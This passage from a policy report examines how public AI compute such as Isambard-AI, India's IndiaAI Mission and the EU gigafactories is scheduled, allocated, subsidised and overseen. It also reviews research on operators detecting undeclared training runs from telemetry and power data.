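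In this calculation, past use loses half its weight every seven days by default. Fair-share only ranks jobs and never forbids them, so a project with a factor near zero can still start a job at once when nobody else wants the chips.

Isambard-AI runs Slurm, but BriCS's *Job scheduling* describes limits on jobs, not a priority formula, so the example illustrates fair-share in general and may not match how Bristol orders its queue. Recent versions of Slurm also default to a different method, Fair Tree, which compares accounts level by level instead of scoring each one with this formula.

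Starting jobs strictly in ranked order would waste a lot of capacity. If the top job needs 200 nodes and only 150 are free, all 150 would stay idle until another 50 became available. Slurm avoids this through backfill, which lets a lower-ranked job use the idle nodes as long as it will finish before the top job is due to start.

In an example from BriCS, nodes are free for 90 minutes before another job needs them. A job that requests twelve hours will not fit, but if its owner sets a minimum run time of one hour, Slurm can start it in the gap and let it run for as long as the nodes stay free. Backfill therefore favours short or flexible jobs, and users who can estimate their run times. It should not delay the large job at the top of the queue, because Slurm stops the smaller jobs when their time is up.

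### How Isambard-AI's rules favour some work

Operators add their own rules on top of the ranking. BriCS's *Resource Management Model* puts fast access to small amounts of compute ahead of keeping every chip busy. BriCS expects AI researchers to work differently from people running physics simulations. Someone looking for a bug may need four chips for ten minutes, then another ten minutes after changing a line of code. If each attempt waits three hours in a queue, a few attempts take up the whole day.

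For this kind of work, BriCS keeps a small pool of nodes on the main part of Isambard-AI. A user can run one job there at a time, on up to 16 chips for up to eight hours, and can queue one more. BriCS adds a 50 per cent surcharge, so a job that runs on all 16 chips for eight hours uses up 192 GPU-hours of the project's allocation instead of 128. A Gateway project that ran all its jobs this way would get about 6,700 GPU-hours of work from its 10,000.

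The surcharge is more like a fee for skipping the queue than a penalty on interactive work. It gives people a reason to return to the ordinary queue when they can wait, which keeps the pool free for those who can't. BriCS has accepted that some nodes in the pool will be idle some of the time, because otherwise the pool would be no faster than the queue.

#### The 24-hour limit

No ordinary job on Isambard-AI may run for more than 24 hours. BriCS says that a job that runs for days keeps nodes unavailable to other users, makes backfill harder and lengthens everyone's wait. It adds that short jobs let staff install security patches without ending anyone's job partway through, and limit how much work a user can lose if a node fails.

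Training a large model can take weeks, so its developers have to split the run into separate jobs that fit within the cluster's time limit. They save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state, before each job ends and load it when the next one starts. Users can set Slurm, the scheduling software, to start each job after the previous one, but the next job may still have to wait for nodes. With a one-day limit, a thirty-day run needs at least thirty jobs. If the 29 restarts each wait six hours, the run takes more than 37 days, although the waiting uses no GPU-hours.

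Teams that train large models already save checkpoints because hardware fails, so the limit adds little technical work for them. It is harder for newcomers. Slurm automatically restarts a job after a node fault, but from the beginning, so a user who has not written code to save and reload checkpoints loses all progress.

#### Limits on size and pace

BriCS has a cap of 32 GPUs across all of a project's jobs, too few for a large training run, but it appears to apply only to Phase 1, the small first instalment of the machine. BriCS lists the cap separately from the limits on the interactive pool, which exists only on Phase 2. Phase 1 offers users 38 nodes, or 152 chips, so without a cap one project could easily fill it. Phase 2 offers 1,320 nodes, or 5,280 chips, and has no published limit on GPUs per project.

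On Phase 2, BriCS limits the number of jobs instead. In the main queue, each user may have up to 256 jobs running and up to 512 running or waiting. A project with ten members can therefore have ten times as many jobs in the queue as a project with one. This might matter for a team testing thousands of small variations of a model, but it makes no difference to a single big training job, which counts as one job however many nodes it uses.

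BriCS asks, but does not require, users who need 256 nodes (1,024 chips) or more to start their jobs outside Bristol's working hours, so that others can run small jobs by day. Budgets do more to keep such large jobs rare, because running 256 nodes for a full day uses about 24,600 GPU-hours, more than an entire Rapid Access award.

BriCS expects projects to use their computing time evenly and considers it unfair to use a year's allocation in one month. This may restrict large training runs more than the more visible rules do. Without it, many projects might save their hours until just before their end dates and jam the queue. Some awards set a minimum use for each month or quarter, and projects lose any part of that minimum they don't use. AI Open Access projects also have usage quotas.

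Using an allocation evenly suits a group that runs experiments all year, but large training runs need many chips for a short time. A team with 1.4 million GPU-hours might want 2,000 chips for 29 days and then almost none while it studies the result. If it has to spread those hours evenly over a year, it gets 160 chips and the run takes the whole year, by which time the model may well be out of date. Whether Isambard-AI can host such a run therefore depends at least as much on how strictly UKRI and BriCS apply the quotas as on the size of the allocation.

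### Merit review, lotteries, quotas and auctions

Besides merit review and lotteries, allocators could use need-based quotas or auctions. Quotas would give each group time based on what its work requires or how little compute it can get elsewhere. In an auction, users would bid for time with money or with credits from the programme. AIRR, EuroHPC and ACCESS do not auction time or allocate it mainly by need, so the case for and against these two methods rests more on reasoning than on experience with state AI clusters.

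Merit review is usually the slowest method. A lottery needs only an eligibility check and a draw, and an auction can close in a day. In EuroHPC's Large Scale mode, an expert panel can decide in ten working days. That is fast enough for most research, but perhaps not for a start-up that needs to test a product next week.

Merit review also requires the most work from applicants. Suppose 100 teams enter a distributed review and each spends ten hours assessing five proposals. If 20 teams win, the unsuccessful teams have supplied 800 of the 1,000 hours of skilled work. UKRI doesn't have to recruit outside reviewers or convene panels, but much of the work passes to the applicants. That seems fair for a million GPU-hours but would be absurd for 10,000, and UKRI rightly doesn't ask it of Gateway applicants.

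A draw is the hardest method to manipulate, provided that applicants were chosen fairly for it. In both of UKRI's partial lotteries, people decide who enters the draw, and UKRI and BIST staff make the final allocation. A well-connected applicant would therefore gain more from influencing how applications are sorted before the draw than from tampering with the draw itself. Merit review is more open to favouritism throughout. Its criteria can also skew the result without anyone acting improperly. For example, AI Open Access gave credit for previous use of GPUs, which helps teams that have already had access to them. Gateway's preference for first-time users has the opposite effect.

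Auctions leave officials little discretion once the rules are fixed, but a money auction would give public machines to the users who could most easily rent private ones. Giving every project the same number of credits to bid with would remove this problem. Teams could bid more in the weeks that mattered most to them and save credits in the others. ACCESS already awards most projects credits, which they exchange for time on particular machines, but it publishes the exchange rates rather than having projects bid against each other. The organisation that runs each machine can reduce or refuse an exchange.

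Need-based quotas direct compute to the people who lack it, but every applicant has a reason to overstate its need, and allocators can rarely check. Programmes address this by looking at how projects use a first instalment before granting more. ACCESS releases the second half of the credits in its smaller awards only after a progress report of up to three pages. UKRI lets Rapid Access projects ask for another 50 per cent once they have used more than 90 per cent of their hours. Actual use is better evidence than a forecast, but a project can inflate it by running unnecessary jobs to pass the 90 per cent threshold.

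Long training runs need a large amount of computing time and, what is harder to arrange, many chips at once for weeks. A lottery is a poor way to provide either, because a team cannot hire engineers or prepare data before it knows whether it will win. A quota that spreads time thinly across many groups may leave each with too little to train anything large. Merit review can justify a big award, and an auction could sell a fixed block of nodes for a month, but only if the operator were willing to keep other users off them. AI Open Access promises winners their GPU-hours, but not that the chips will be available at the same time.

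## Leasing, vouchers and subsidised prices

Researchers with an AIRR award pay nothing for their GPU-hours. Governments cover the cost of the chips, the building and the electricity in different ways, and the arrangement they choose affects who owns the machines, who loses money when chips stand idle, and how easily the state can switch to a cheaper supplier. Many of these arrangements are forms of compute leasing, which means giving or taking temporary use of computing capacity for payment, credits or a subsidised fee.

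| Form | Who holds the chips | What the user pays | Who bears the cost of idle chips | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free award | The state or a university | Nothing | The state | Isambard-AI |
| Sale of state capacity | A public body | An hourly price | The public body | ABCI in Japan |
| Voucher or price subsidy | Private cloud companies | Part of the price, or nothing up to a limit | The cloud company | India, Canada, Shenzhen, AIRR's cloud pilot |
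| Donated credits | Private companies | Nothing until the credits run out | The donor | Genesis Mission in the United States |
| Advance purchase | A private or mixed consortium | Often nothing | The state for the hours it has bought, the consortium for the rest | EU gigafactories |

### Sales and vouchers

Japan sells time on the AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI), a cluster owned by AIST, a public research institute. The cluster's third version opened in January 2025 with about 6,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Companies and universities buy points in advance and spend them by the hour, at a rate that depends on how much of a node they use. Charging for time discourages pointless jobs and spares AIST from judging the merit of each one. It also shuts out anyone without a budget, so a country that sells time may still need grants for its poorer researchers.

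With a voucher, the state pays part of a customer's bill from a private cloud company, which is much quicker than building a cluster. Chinese cities have used vouchers widely. In late 2024 Shenzhen announced up to 500 million yuan a year in vouchers for training AI models, and Shanghai followed in 2025 with 600 million yuan in compute vouchers. Shenzhen's vouchers cover up to half of a rental contract, or 60 per cent for start-ups, with a limit of 10 million yuan.

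A percentage subsidy gives customers less reason to look elsewhere when a cloud company raises its price. If the price goes from 100 to 120 yuan and the state pays half, the customer pays only 10 yuan more. Some of the subsidy can therefore end up as profit for the cloud company.

Canada sets its subsidy rate to favour domestic suppliers. Its AI Compute Access Fund, worth up to C$300 million, opened to small and medium-sized firms in 2025. It pays two-thirds of the cost of compute from Canadian providers but only half the cost from foreign ones. A Canadian provider can therefore charge 50 per cent more than a foreign rival at no extra cost to the customer. If the Canadian provider charges C$150 and the foreign one C$100, the customer pays C$50 either way, but the government pays C$100 for the Canadian compute and C$50 for the foreign compute.

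AIRR's cloud pilot offers a fixed sum instead of a percentage, up to £400,000 a project. At an illustrative £2 per GPU-hour, £400,000 buys 200,000 GPU-hours, ten times a Rapid Access award. A fixed sum gives the firm a reason to look for a low price, because every pound saved buys more computing. But once the firm has spent its credits, the government has no machine to lend to others.

### India's listed suppliers

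India limits the price of computing power and then subsidises it. The IndiaAI Mission, a national programme with about Rs 104 billion to spend over five years, invites cloud companies to bid an hourly price for their chips. The lowest bid, known as L1, sets the rate for companies on the government's list. According to Rajya Sabha (2025), a written answer in the upper house of India's parliament, companies had offered 14,517 GPUs at these rates by March 2025, against a target of 10,000. The average rate was Rs 115 per GPU-hour, and the government would pay up to 40 per cent of it for eligible users, including start-ups, small firms, universities and public agencies.

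Taking 40 per cent off Rs 115 leaves Rs 69, close to the average of Rs 65 that officials have quoted since. Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025) gives the same average for July 2025 and a price of Rs 92 for Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train large models. The average was still Rs 65 in February 2026, according to PIB, the Indian government's press office, although the number of GPUs available had grown to more than 38,000.

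Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates* reports that Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge, compared India's average price with a global price of $2.50–3, or about Rs 259. The average is a poor guide to the size of the discount because it mixes cheap chips with expensive ones. Vaishnaw also gave a bid price of about Rs 150 for high-end computing. A 40 per cent subsidy reduces that to Rs 90, nearly the same as the H100 price.

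On these figures, bidding lowers the global price by about Rs 109 and the subsidy lowers it by another Rs 60, so competition between suppliers may have reduced prices more than public money did. But the global figure could be too high, since large customers often negotiate discounts. Some Indian companies may also have bid low to win a place on the list.

Developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt, get better terms. A person familiar with the scheme, quoted in Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*, says the state covers their entire compute bill, compared with 40 per cent for other work. The state may receive equity in return. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* describes a plan for the government to take a 1–2 per cent stake in Sarvam, a model developer, through convertible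 instruments linked to its subsidised compute. The stake would be worth $15–30 million at the reported valuation of $1.5 billion. Like Britain's Sovereign AI fund, India would then both invest in a company and provide its compute.

The supply of chips seems to have grown faster than their use. By August 2026 the mission had approved 237 projects for 9.318 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That averages about 39,000 GPU-hours per project, roughly twice a Rapid Access award. But the 38,231 GPUs counted in *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026) could supply all of those hours in about ten days. The total may leave out awards to foundation-model developers, which officials list separately, so actual use could be much higher. Even so, the 38,000 figure counts the GPUs suppliers have offered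 and is a poor measure of how much Indian researchers are using.

Idle chips cost the Indian government very little, because it subsidises only the hours that users take. The suppliers carry the risk. They are likely to offer capacity to global firms, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). If those firms pay more than the Indian rate, suppliers will want to serve them first, and the government will have to hold suppliers to their offers.

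### Company contributions to the Genesis Mission

The United States relies more on donations. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission aims, among other things, to create a national AI platform for science. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that 11 companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to the mission's consortium in October 2026. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, together about 70 per cent of the total.

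The $2.4 billion total is not equivalent to a public budget of the same size. It combines software with computing time, so nobody can convert it into GPU-hours, and a credit's face value can be well above what it costs the donor. If a company prices an hour at $3 and spends $1 to supply it, a donation with a face value of $200 million costs it about $67 million, and possibly less if the chips would otherwise have been idle.

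Donors can also gain, because scientists who learn to use a company's tools may pay for them once the credits run out. The department required private partners on large teams applying for a separate $293 million funding call. Companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and non-profits among the participants in the first 278 awards, Wilkinson reports. A technology company could therefore give credits to the programme, work on a project it funds and later sell services to the same researchers.

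AIRR's cloud pilot gives the government more control than donated credits would. The government buys the credits with public money, so officials can set the total and choose which companies may supply them. With donations, the companies decide how much to give. Donations are fine for a short project, but a laboratory planning five years of work needs to know who will pay in the third year.

### How the EU buys gigafactory time

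The EU is about to order computing time in facilities that have not been built yet. The Council of the European Union allowed two forms of support, buying computing time in advance and paying towards the equipment, and EuroHPC chose the first. The purchase is a joint procurement, in which EuroHPC runs one tender and signs contracts on behalf of the EU and of national authorities that want a share. When the tender opened, eighteen member states had signed the agreement behind it, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website.

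Under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), each winning consortium signs a framework contract lasting about six and a half years, with up to 18 months for construction and five years of service. The consortium offers an hourly price for each type of chip. Public payments begin once the site has passed a technical audit and is ready to operate, and continue throughout the service period. The consortium must therefore raise the construction money itself, but it can show lenders a guaranteed public order.

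| | Medium-scale site | Large-scale site |
|---|---|---|
| Planned number | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips in the first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| EU purchase in the first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Further EU purchase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

The chip numbers are in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, and the purchase amounts are per site. National governments must at least match each EU purchase. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reports that Portugal, for example, has up to €200 million for computing time at its proposed site in Sines. That is the amount a large site needs from national governments in the first phase.

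*Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, July 2026) put the expected investment at about €10 billion of public money and €20 billion of private money, but the firm commitments are much smaller. The EU has committed €1 billion so far, or €2 billion with matching national money. The other €4 billion expected from the EU depends on its 2028–2034 budget, which negotiators have yet to agree.

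#### What the public money buys

An advance purchase will probably buy less than the 34 per cent of a site's time that full equipment funding would have secured, because the hourly price also has to cover electricity, staff, financing and profit. At an illustrative €2 an hour, the first €200 million for a medium-scale site would buy five years' continuous use of about 2,300 chips, or 9 per cent of the minimum 25,000. The same calculation gives 11 per cent for a large site. The real price may well be higher, since the contracts include managed software and support as well as chips.

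The 17 per cent cap also applies to these purchases. A large site's equipment would have to cost about €5.9 billion for the site to receive the full €1 billion over both phases. EuroHPC estimates that an entire gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion. A €5 billion site could receive no more than €850 million from the EU, even if it spent its whole budget on computing equipment.

Half of the public computing time at medium-scale sites, and 40 per cent at large ones, will initially go to ready-to-use services such as hosted models, which EuroHPC considers especially useful to public administrations and small firms. The rest will go to platforms for building and training models, including direct access to the machines for expert users. This mix is sensible for spreading the use of AI, but it leaves less public time for training the frontier models that the Council cited to justify gigafactories.

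When a public authority asks, the consortium must try to provide a single, undivided block of chips as a priority, which helps teams with very large training runs. AIRR has not promised this. But the consortium only has to do so on a "best-efforts basis", and public jobs share the site with those of commercial customers. A consortium that has already promised most of its chips to a large company may have no such block to offer.

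Under the regulation, access to the EU's share of computing time is free for public bodies, for small firms and growing companies doing their own innovation work, and for industrial projects with certain EU research funding. The governing board must intervene if one type of user gets far too much or too little time compared with demand. Each site's operator must report every January on how the EU's share is used.

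#### Control and outside customers

The public buyers want a European company in charge but need outside money and technology. The consortium's EU-controlled coordinator must actively lead the project, so a foreign company cannot simply put a European partner's name on the bid. Other members may come from any OECD country and from some other countries. Chip and equipment suppliers can also join, but the regulation then requires stronger safeguards against conflicts of interest.

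National governments that fund a site vote on its public oversight in proportion to their contributions, and decisions need at least 75 per cent of all votes. The public side will not own any machines when the contract ends. If the EU had paid for equipment instead, EuroHPC would have owned part of the cluster for at least five years. If the consortium later took over that part, the EU would have received extra access time in return for its remaining value.

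The consortium can sell capacity outside the public share to customers anywhere in the world. EuroHPC explicitly allows hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, to become anchor customers, meaning large early buyers whose orders make a site commercially viable. Hyperscalers can run their own services on the capacity they rent, and those services may be exempt from the sovereignty rules that apply to the rest of the site. The consortium must still screen users across the whole facility, including the hyperscalers' own customers. Screening those customers well will probably be hard because another company controls their accounts.

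In a letter sent before the call opened, EAIF (2026) asked EuroHPC to reserve capacity for European organisations and admit non-EU users only where this clearly served European interests. EuroHPC did not adopt this restriction for the commercial share. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that the customers needed to make such large sites viable will probably include the companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. The best answer to this objection is that a half-empty European site would not help Europe much either. EuroHPC asks bidders for a time-bound plan to widen their customer base, but a consortium will find it hard to drop a customer that covers most of its costs.

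#### How far selection has got

EuroHPC had not selected any gigafactory by early December 2026. It opened the call on 30 July with a deadline of 12 November, then extended the deadline to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the extension came after no one had bid. The lack of bids is weak evidence of low interest, since three weeks remained and consortia often submit complicated bids at the last moment.

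On 5 November EuroHPC gave medium-scale sites another two months so that member states could finish their budget procedures and submit financial commitments, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the regulation, which requires a state to commit its share before the call opens. The extension suggests that securing national money has been at least as much of an obstacle as attracting private interest.

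Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026) reports that Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton formed a group in mid-November to bid for a Nordic-Baltic site. The deadline for large sites has now passed. In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU promised a selection in early 2027 and operation within 18 months. That now looks optimistic for medium-scale sites, whose bids are not due until February. If their contracts are signed in mid-2027, some may not open until the end of 2028.

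Public control can put off private bidders, as it did in South Korea. In 2025 the government twice sought a private partner for a national AI computing centre and received no bids. It had wanted the public side to hold 51 per cent of the shares, with a right to make the private partner buy them back. After it gave up majority control and dropped the buyback, a consortium led by Samsung SDS bid. The government also spent about 1.5 trillion won on some 13,000 GPUs for Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao to house and run, so it did not have to build a data centre first.

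### Owning compared with renting

The cost of an hour on a state-owned chip depends heavily on how much of the time people use it:

Cost per GPU-hour = total cost ÷ (chips × hours × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of available hours in which the chips do work for users. Suppose a government spends £300 million, including electricity and staff, to run 5,000 chips for five years. This provides 219 million chip-hours. Each hour used costs £1.71 at 80 per cent utilisation and £3.42 at 40 per cent.

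The global price that Vaishnaw quoted was worth roughly £2 to £2.40 at the time. At £2, owning is cheaper if utilisation stays above 68 per cent, and at £2.40 the threshold is 57 per cent. A busy national machine can exceed these thresholds, but only if enough users are ready when it opens. Operators also have good reasons to leave some chips idle. BriCS does so on Isambard-AI to give people quick access for short jobs, which slightly raises the average cost of an hour.

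#### Obsolescence

A five-year life may be too long to assume, because Cambridge began replacing Dawn less than three years after it arrived. If the £300 million machine were worth running for only three years, and the government saved nothing by closing it early, an hour at 80 per cent utilisation would cost £2.85.

Rental prices can also fall while the owner is still paying off its chips. Suppose renting costs £2.50 an hour in the first year and gets 20 per cent cheaper each year. The average over five years is £1.68, less than the £1.71 for the owned machine at 80 per cent. A government that compared only first-year prices would think owning saved it almost a third. Prices do not always fall, however, and owning a cluster guarantees access to its chips during a shortage, when there may be none to rent.

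In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) argues against compute subsidies in general. He writes that computing gets cheaper without government help, while someone has to collect Indian-language data, so public money should go to data. This is a good reason not to buy far more chips than people can use. It is less convincing for a team that needs compute now, since a start-up could close before prices fall.

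Renting protects a government from obsolescence only if it can leave or renegotiate. The EU will commit to buying computing time for five years, at prices that bidders set for each chip type for the whole contract. If the market price halves in the third year, the EU could still owe the original price. The second phase offers better protection by capping the price of a given amount of computing performance at the level in the original bid, but the EU would still miss some of the savings if newer chips made computing much cheaper.

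Owning some chips and renting others is therefore often the safest choice. A government can own enough to meet the demand it is confident of, and rent more for peaks and for work that needs newer hardware. AIRR's cloud pilot is small enough to test this without much risk.

#### Resale of awards

When the state sells compute below the market price, the buyer can profit by reselling it. An Indian start-up that pays Rs 92 for a GPU-hour worth Rs 259 elsewhere could resell it at Rs 200 and make Rs 108. On an award of 39,000 GPU-hours, the profit would be about Rs 4.2 million. It could be even larger if the award were free.

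Operators can prevent the simplest form of resale by tying accounts to named people, as Bristol does when it limits invitations to employees of organisations on the award. Indirect resale is harder to stop. A firm could do paid work for an outside client on its subsidised chips, or move its own research onto them and rent out the machines it already has. Each job would look normal to the operator. Requiring firms to pay part of the price and releasing computing time in stages both reduce the temptation to resell, but some temptation remains as long as the subsidised price is below the market price.

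#### Dependence on suppliers

A government that owns a cluster still depends on other suppliers, mostly American companies, for chips, spare parts and software updates. Quartz (2026) reports that the European Commission has signed letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, to help gigafactory bidders obtain chips. EuroHPC asks for a European software stack within four years of opening but only encourages European chips, which is realistic because few are available for this kind of work.

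Renting also makes a government dependent on the cloud company, which can change its prices when a contract ends or give other customers priority. Vouchers can shift this dependence to users. A start-up that spends a year building its product around one provider's tools may find it expensive to move when its credits run out, and may end up paying that provider the full price. Governments could reduce the risk by requiring approved clouds to support common software and let customers take their data and models elsewhere without a fee. They have the most bargaining power before they issue the first voucher.

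## What operators can see, and when a training run counts as large

The operator of a state-run cluster can learn a good deal about every job from the machines' records. The allocator judges a project on paper before it starts, so these records are the best chance of learning how the project then uses its computing time.

### Records that leave users' files closed

The operator knows who its users are. Under the University of Bristol's *Data Privacy Policy*, the Isambard-AI team keeps each user's name, email address, employer and role, plus the project's description and the body that awarded it time. Logs add accounting data, the IP addresses people connect from, and traces of what they did on the system. Bristol passes accounting reports and user profiles to allocators, funders, cybersecurity partners and users' employers. It keeps project records until two years after the service closes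 and other system logs for up to five years, so even well after a model's release, it could probably still work out who had trained it.

The scheduler records how many chips each job asked for and when the job started and finished. Isambard-AI limits each job to 24 hours, so a month of training appears in the log as many separate jobs. Anyone looking for large training runs therefore has to add up jobs by project.

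Telemetry, the measurements that machines record automatically, shows operators more detail. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) describes a dataset that combines the scheduler's log from TX-Gaia, a cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with readings of chip activity, memory use, temperature and file traffic. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses power readings from the same cluster, taken ten times a second for every GPU with a job. Changes in the number of chips in use explained only 31 per cent of the variation in power from one five-minute period to the next. The rest came from changes inside running jobs, which the scheduler does not record.

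Operators have ordinary reasons to collect this data, such as saving energy. *Minos* (2026) sorts GPU jobs by power use and performance for this purpose. Power data can also reveal something about the work. *Exploring the Frontiers of Energy Efficiency using Power Management at System Scale* (2024) used project codes to identify the scientific field of each job on Frontier, a large American supercomputer, and compared three months of power readings. Many fields had recognisable power patterns, because people in the same field tend to run similar programs.

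| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Account and project records | Who ran the job, for which employer and under which award | Whether the work matches the award |
| Scheduler log | Number of chips, start and finish times | What the program did |
| Chip readings | Activity, memory use, power, temperature | Which model and which data |
| Network traffic | How much the chips exchange, and how much data leaves the site | The contents |
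| Power supply to the building | Total load and any regular rise and fall | Which user is responsible |

Bristol's early plans for these logs dealt mainly with intruders. According to *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop* (2024), the team wanted a reliable audit trail and a way to limit the damage from an incident. The team planned to send logs from every system to an off-site security centre, which would feed a switch for cutting off the network.

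Someone has to open the files to find out what data a model learned from or what its code does. Reading the code rarely shows what the model can do, so someone also has to test it. Some operators expressly reserve the right to look. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, tells users of its research computing service that it may monitor any data or software they store there. The University of Bristol's *ISP-18 Investigation of computer use policy* sets out when the university may access accounts, communications and data, and requires appropriate authorisation.

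### Telling training from other work

Several teams have tried to tell from telemetry alone whether a chip is training a model. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports the broadest test so far, with 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU. The runs covered training, inference and unrelated work such as physics simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, the researchers read nine built-in counters, including chip activity, memory use, power and temperature. They then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to recognise training.

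The method was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It caught 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of everything else. It works because training includes a backward pass, which inference lacks. After the model processes some text in a forward pass, the backward pass calculates how each of the model's parameters should change, which takes about twice as much computation. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text.

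A 3 per cent false-alarm rate still produces many false warnings on a busy machine. Suppose users declare 10,000 jobs as inference, and 100 of them are really training. The program would catch about 99 of those and wrongly flag about 300 inference jobs, so three-quarters of its warnings would be false. An operator could reduce the number of false alarms by waiting for repeated warnings about the same job.

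The test runs were also short, averaging five minutes each and totalling about 117 GPU-hours, and the researchers wrote or chose every one. Real users mix training with testing, leave jobs idle by mistake and run unusual code, so the 98 per cent accuracy may not hold for their jobs.

Deliberate disguise lowers the detection rate further. Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds of inventing disguises and retraining the program to recognise them. In the last round, the evader could study the program's inner workings, and detection of unfamiliar disguises fell to 43–87 per cent. Detection was at least 99.6 per cent for disguises that used several chips at once. This is encouraging because any large training run needs many chips, but the tests used no more than eight.

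#### When the operator is the one under suspicion

These readings are only as trustworthy as whoever controls them. On Isambard-AI that is the university, which has no obvious reason to hide a user's training run. At an EU gigafactory, the public funders might want to check what the consortium itself was running, but the consortium would control the software that reports the readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that tamper-resistant hardware would protect the counters in such a case, but providing that hardware is a separate problem.

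Another option is to measure a chip's power use from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings covering seventeen openly available language models and twenty-five kinds of non-AI work. Their program distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were new to it. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. The program detected three of them at least 99 per cent of the time, even when the disguise was new to it. It detected the fourth 48 to 88 per cent of the time, and at least 98 per cent after the researchers added a rule to look for the brief dip in power when a model's weights are updated.

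An inspector would need physical access to the chips, though, and the recordings all came from a single chip. A meter on the building's power supply would be far easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes looking for a regular pulse in that meter's readings. Chips training one model together compute hard, then pause to exchange results, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. The frequency drifts as parts of the machine slow down, so the method tracks the pulse over time instead of searching for one fixed frequency.

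In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs in five-minute windows, with false alarms 1 per cent of the time. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of windows, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way. In small training experiments, that disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to produce an equally good model. All the power data were synthetic, and other work with a similar rhythm can set off false alarms. I trust the general result that hiding a large run takes substantial extra compute more than I trust any of the percentages.

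All three studies are about detecting whether a chip is training a model. On a state AI cluster, chips are very often training models for projects that have permission to do so. Classification is more useful there for spotting projects that do something other than what they declared, and for separating training from other work when an operator wants to measure the size of a training run.

### Bristol's powers to ask, stop and exclude

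The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's access terms require users to supply information about their "Material" when the centre reasonably asks for it to check that they are complying. The term covers software, data and any results that users derive on the machine, so it appears to include a trained model. The centre may share details of projects and Material with UKRI, and with any British government or judicial authority that requires them.

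The terms let Bristol suspend access if the centre or UKRI thinks a user is breaking them. Bristol may also halt a running program, or stop or slow a data transfer, when necessary to protect its legitimate interests, the machine, or other users' work or data, even if no one has broken the terms. Stopping a transfer could be particularly useful with a dangerous model, because it might keep the model on the machine while staff investigated.

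Bristol may end access altogether after a material breach, or if it reasonably decides that someone's use poses a security risk to the system "or any third party". A model that is very good at breaking into computers arguably poses such a risk, even if its developer has followed every rule. But the drafters were more likely thinking of hacked accounts and malicious software, so a developer could dispute the broader reading.

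Users may also use their computing time only for the work it was awarded for. Under the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy*, a team awarded time for materials science would be in breach if it trained a chatbot, even a harmless one. For minor breaches, the centre may inform the project lead or the body that awarded the time. In serious cases, users can expect to be suspended during an investigation, and the university may report lawbreaking to the police.

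The government has described enforcement in similar terms. In April 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what contract terms, monitoring or audits prevented people from using AIRR to train models in breach of copyright. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied that users sign binding access agreements. She said the consequences of "evidence or reasonable suspicion" of a breach may include an investigation by the host university, suspension or termination of access, withdrawal of computing time and contractual remedies, according to Parallel Parliament.

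She did not mention any routine inspection of code, data or models, although the question had asked about monitoring. A single answer about copyright doesn't prove that such inspections never happen. BIST can demand an audit, but an audit too begins only when somebody asks for it. So a project that looks respectable and causes no trouble could probably train a model from start to finish without anyone outside the team examining it.

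### From GPU-hours to FLOP

Laws on powerful AI models usually define size in FLOP, while AIRR awards time in GPU-hours. The conversion is:

FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

The 3,600 converts hours to seconds. Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second. Utilisation here means the fraction of peak speed a job reaches while it runs, not the share of hours in which the chip is busy.

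Nvidia gives the peak speed of the GH200, the chip in Isambard-AI, as 990 trillion (about 10¹⁵) operations a second for the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. The assumed utilisation of 40 per cent is reasonable for a well-tuned large run but optimistic for a beginner's.

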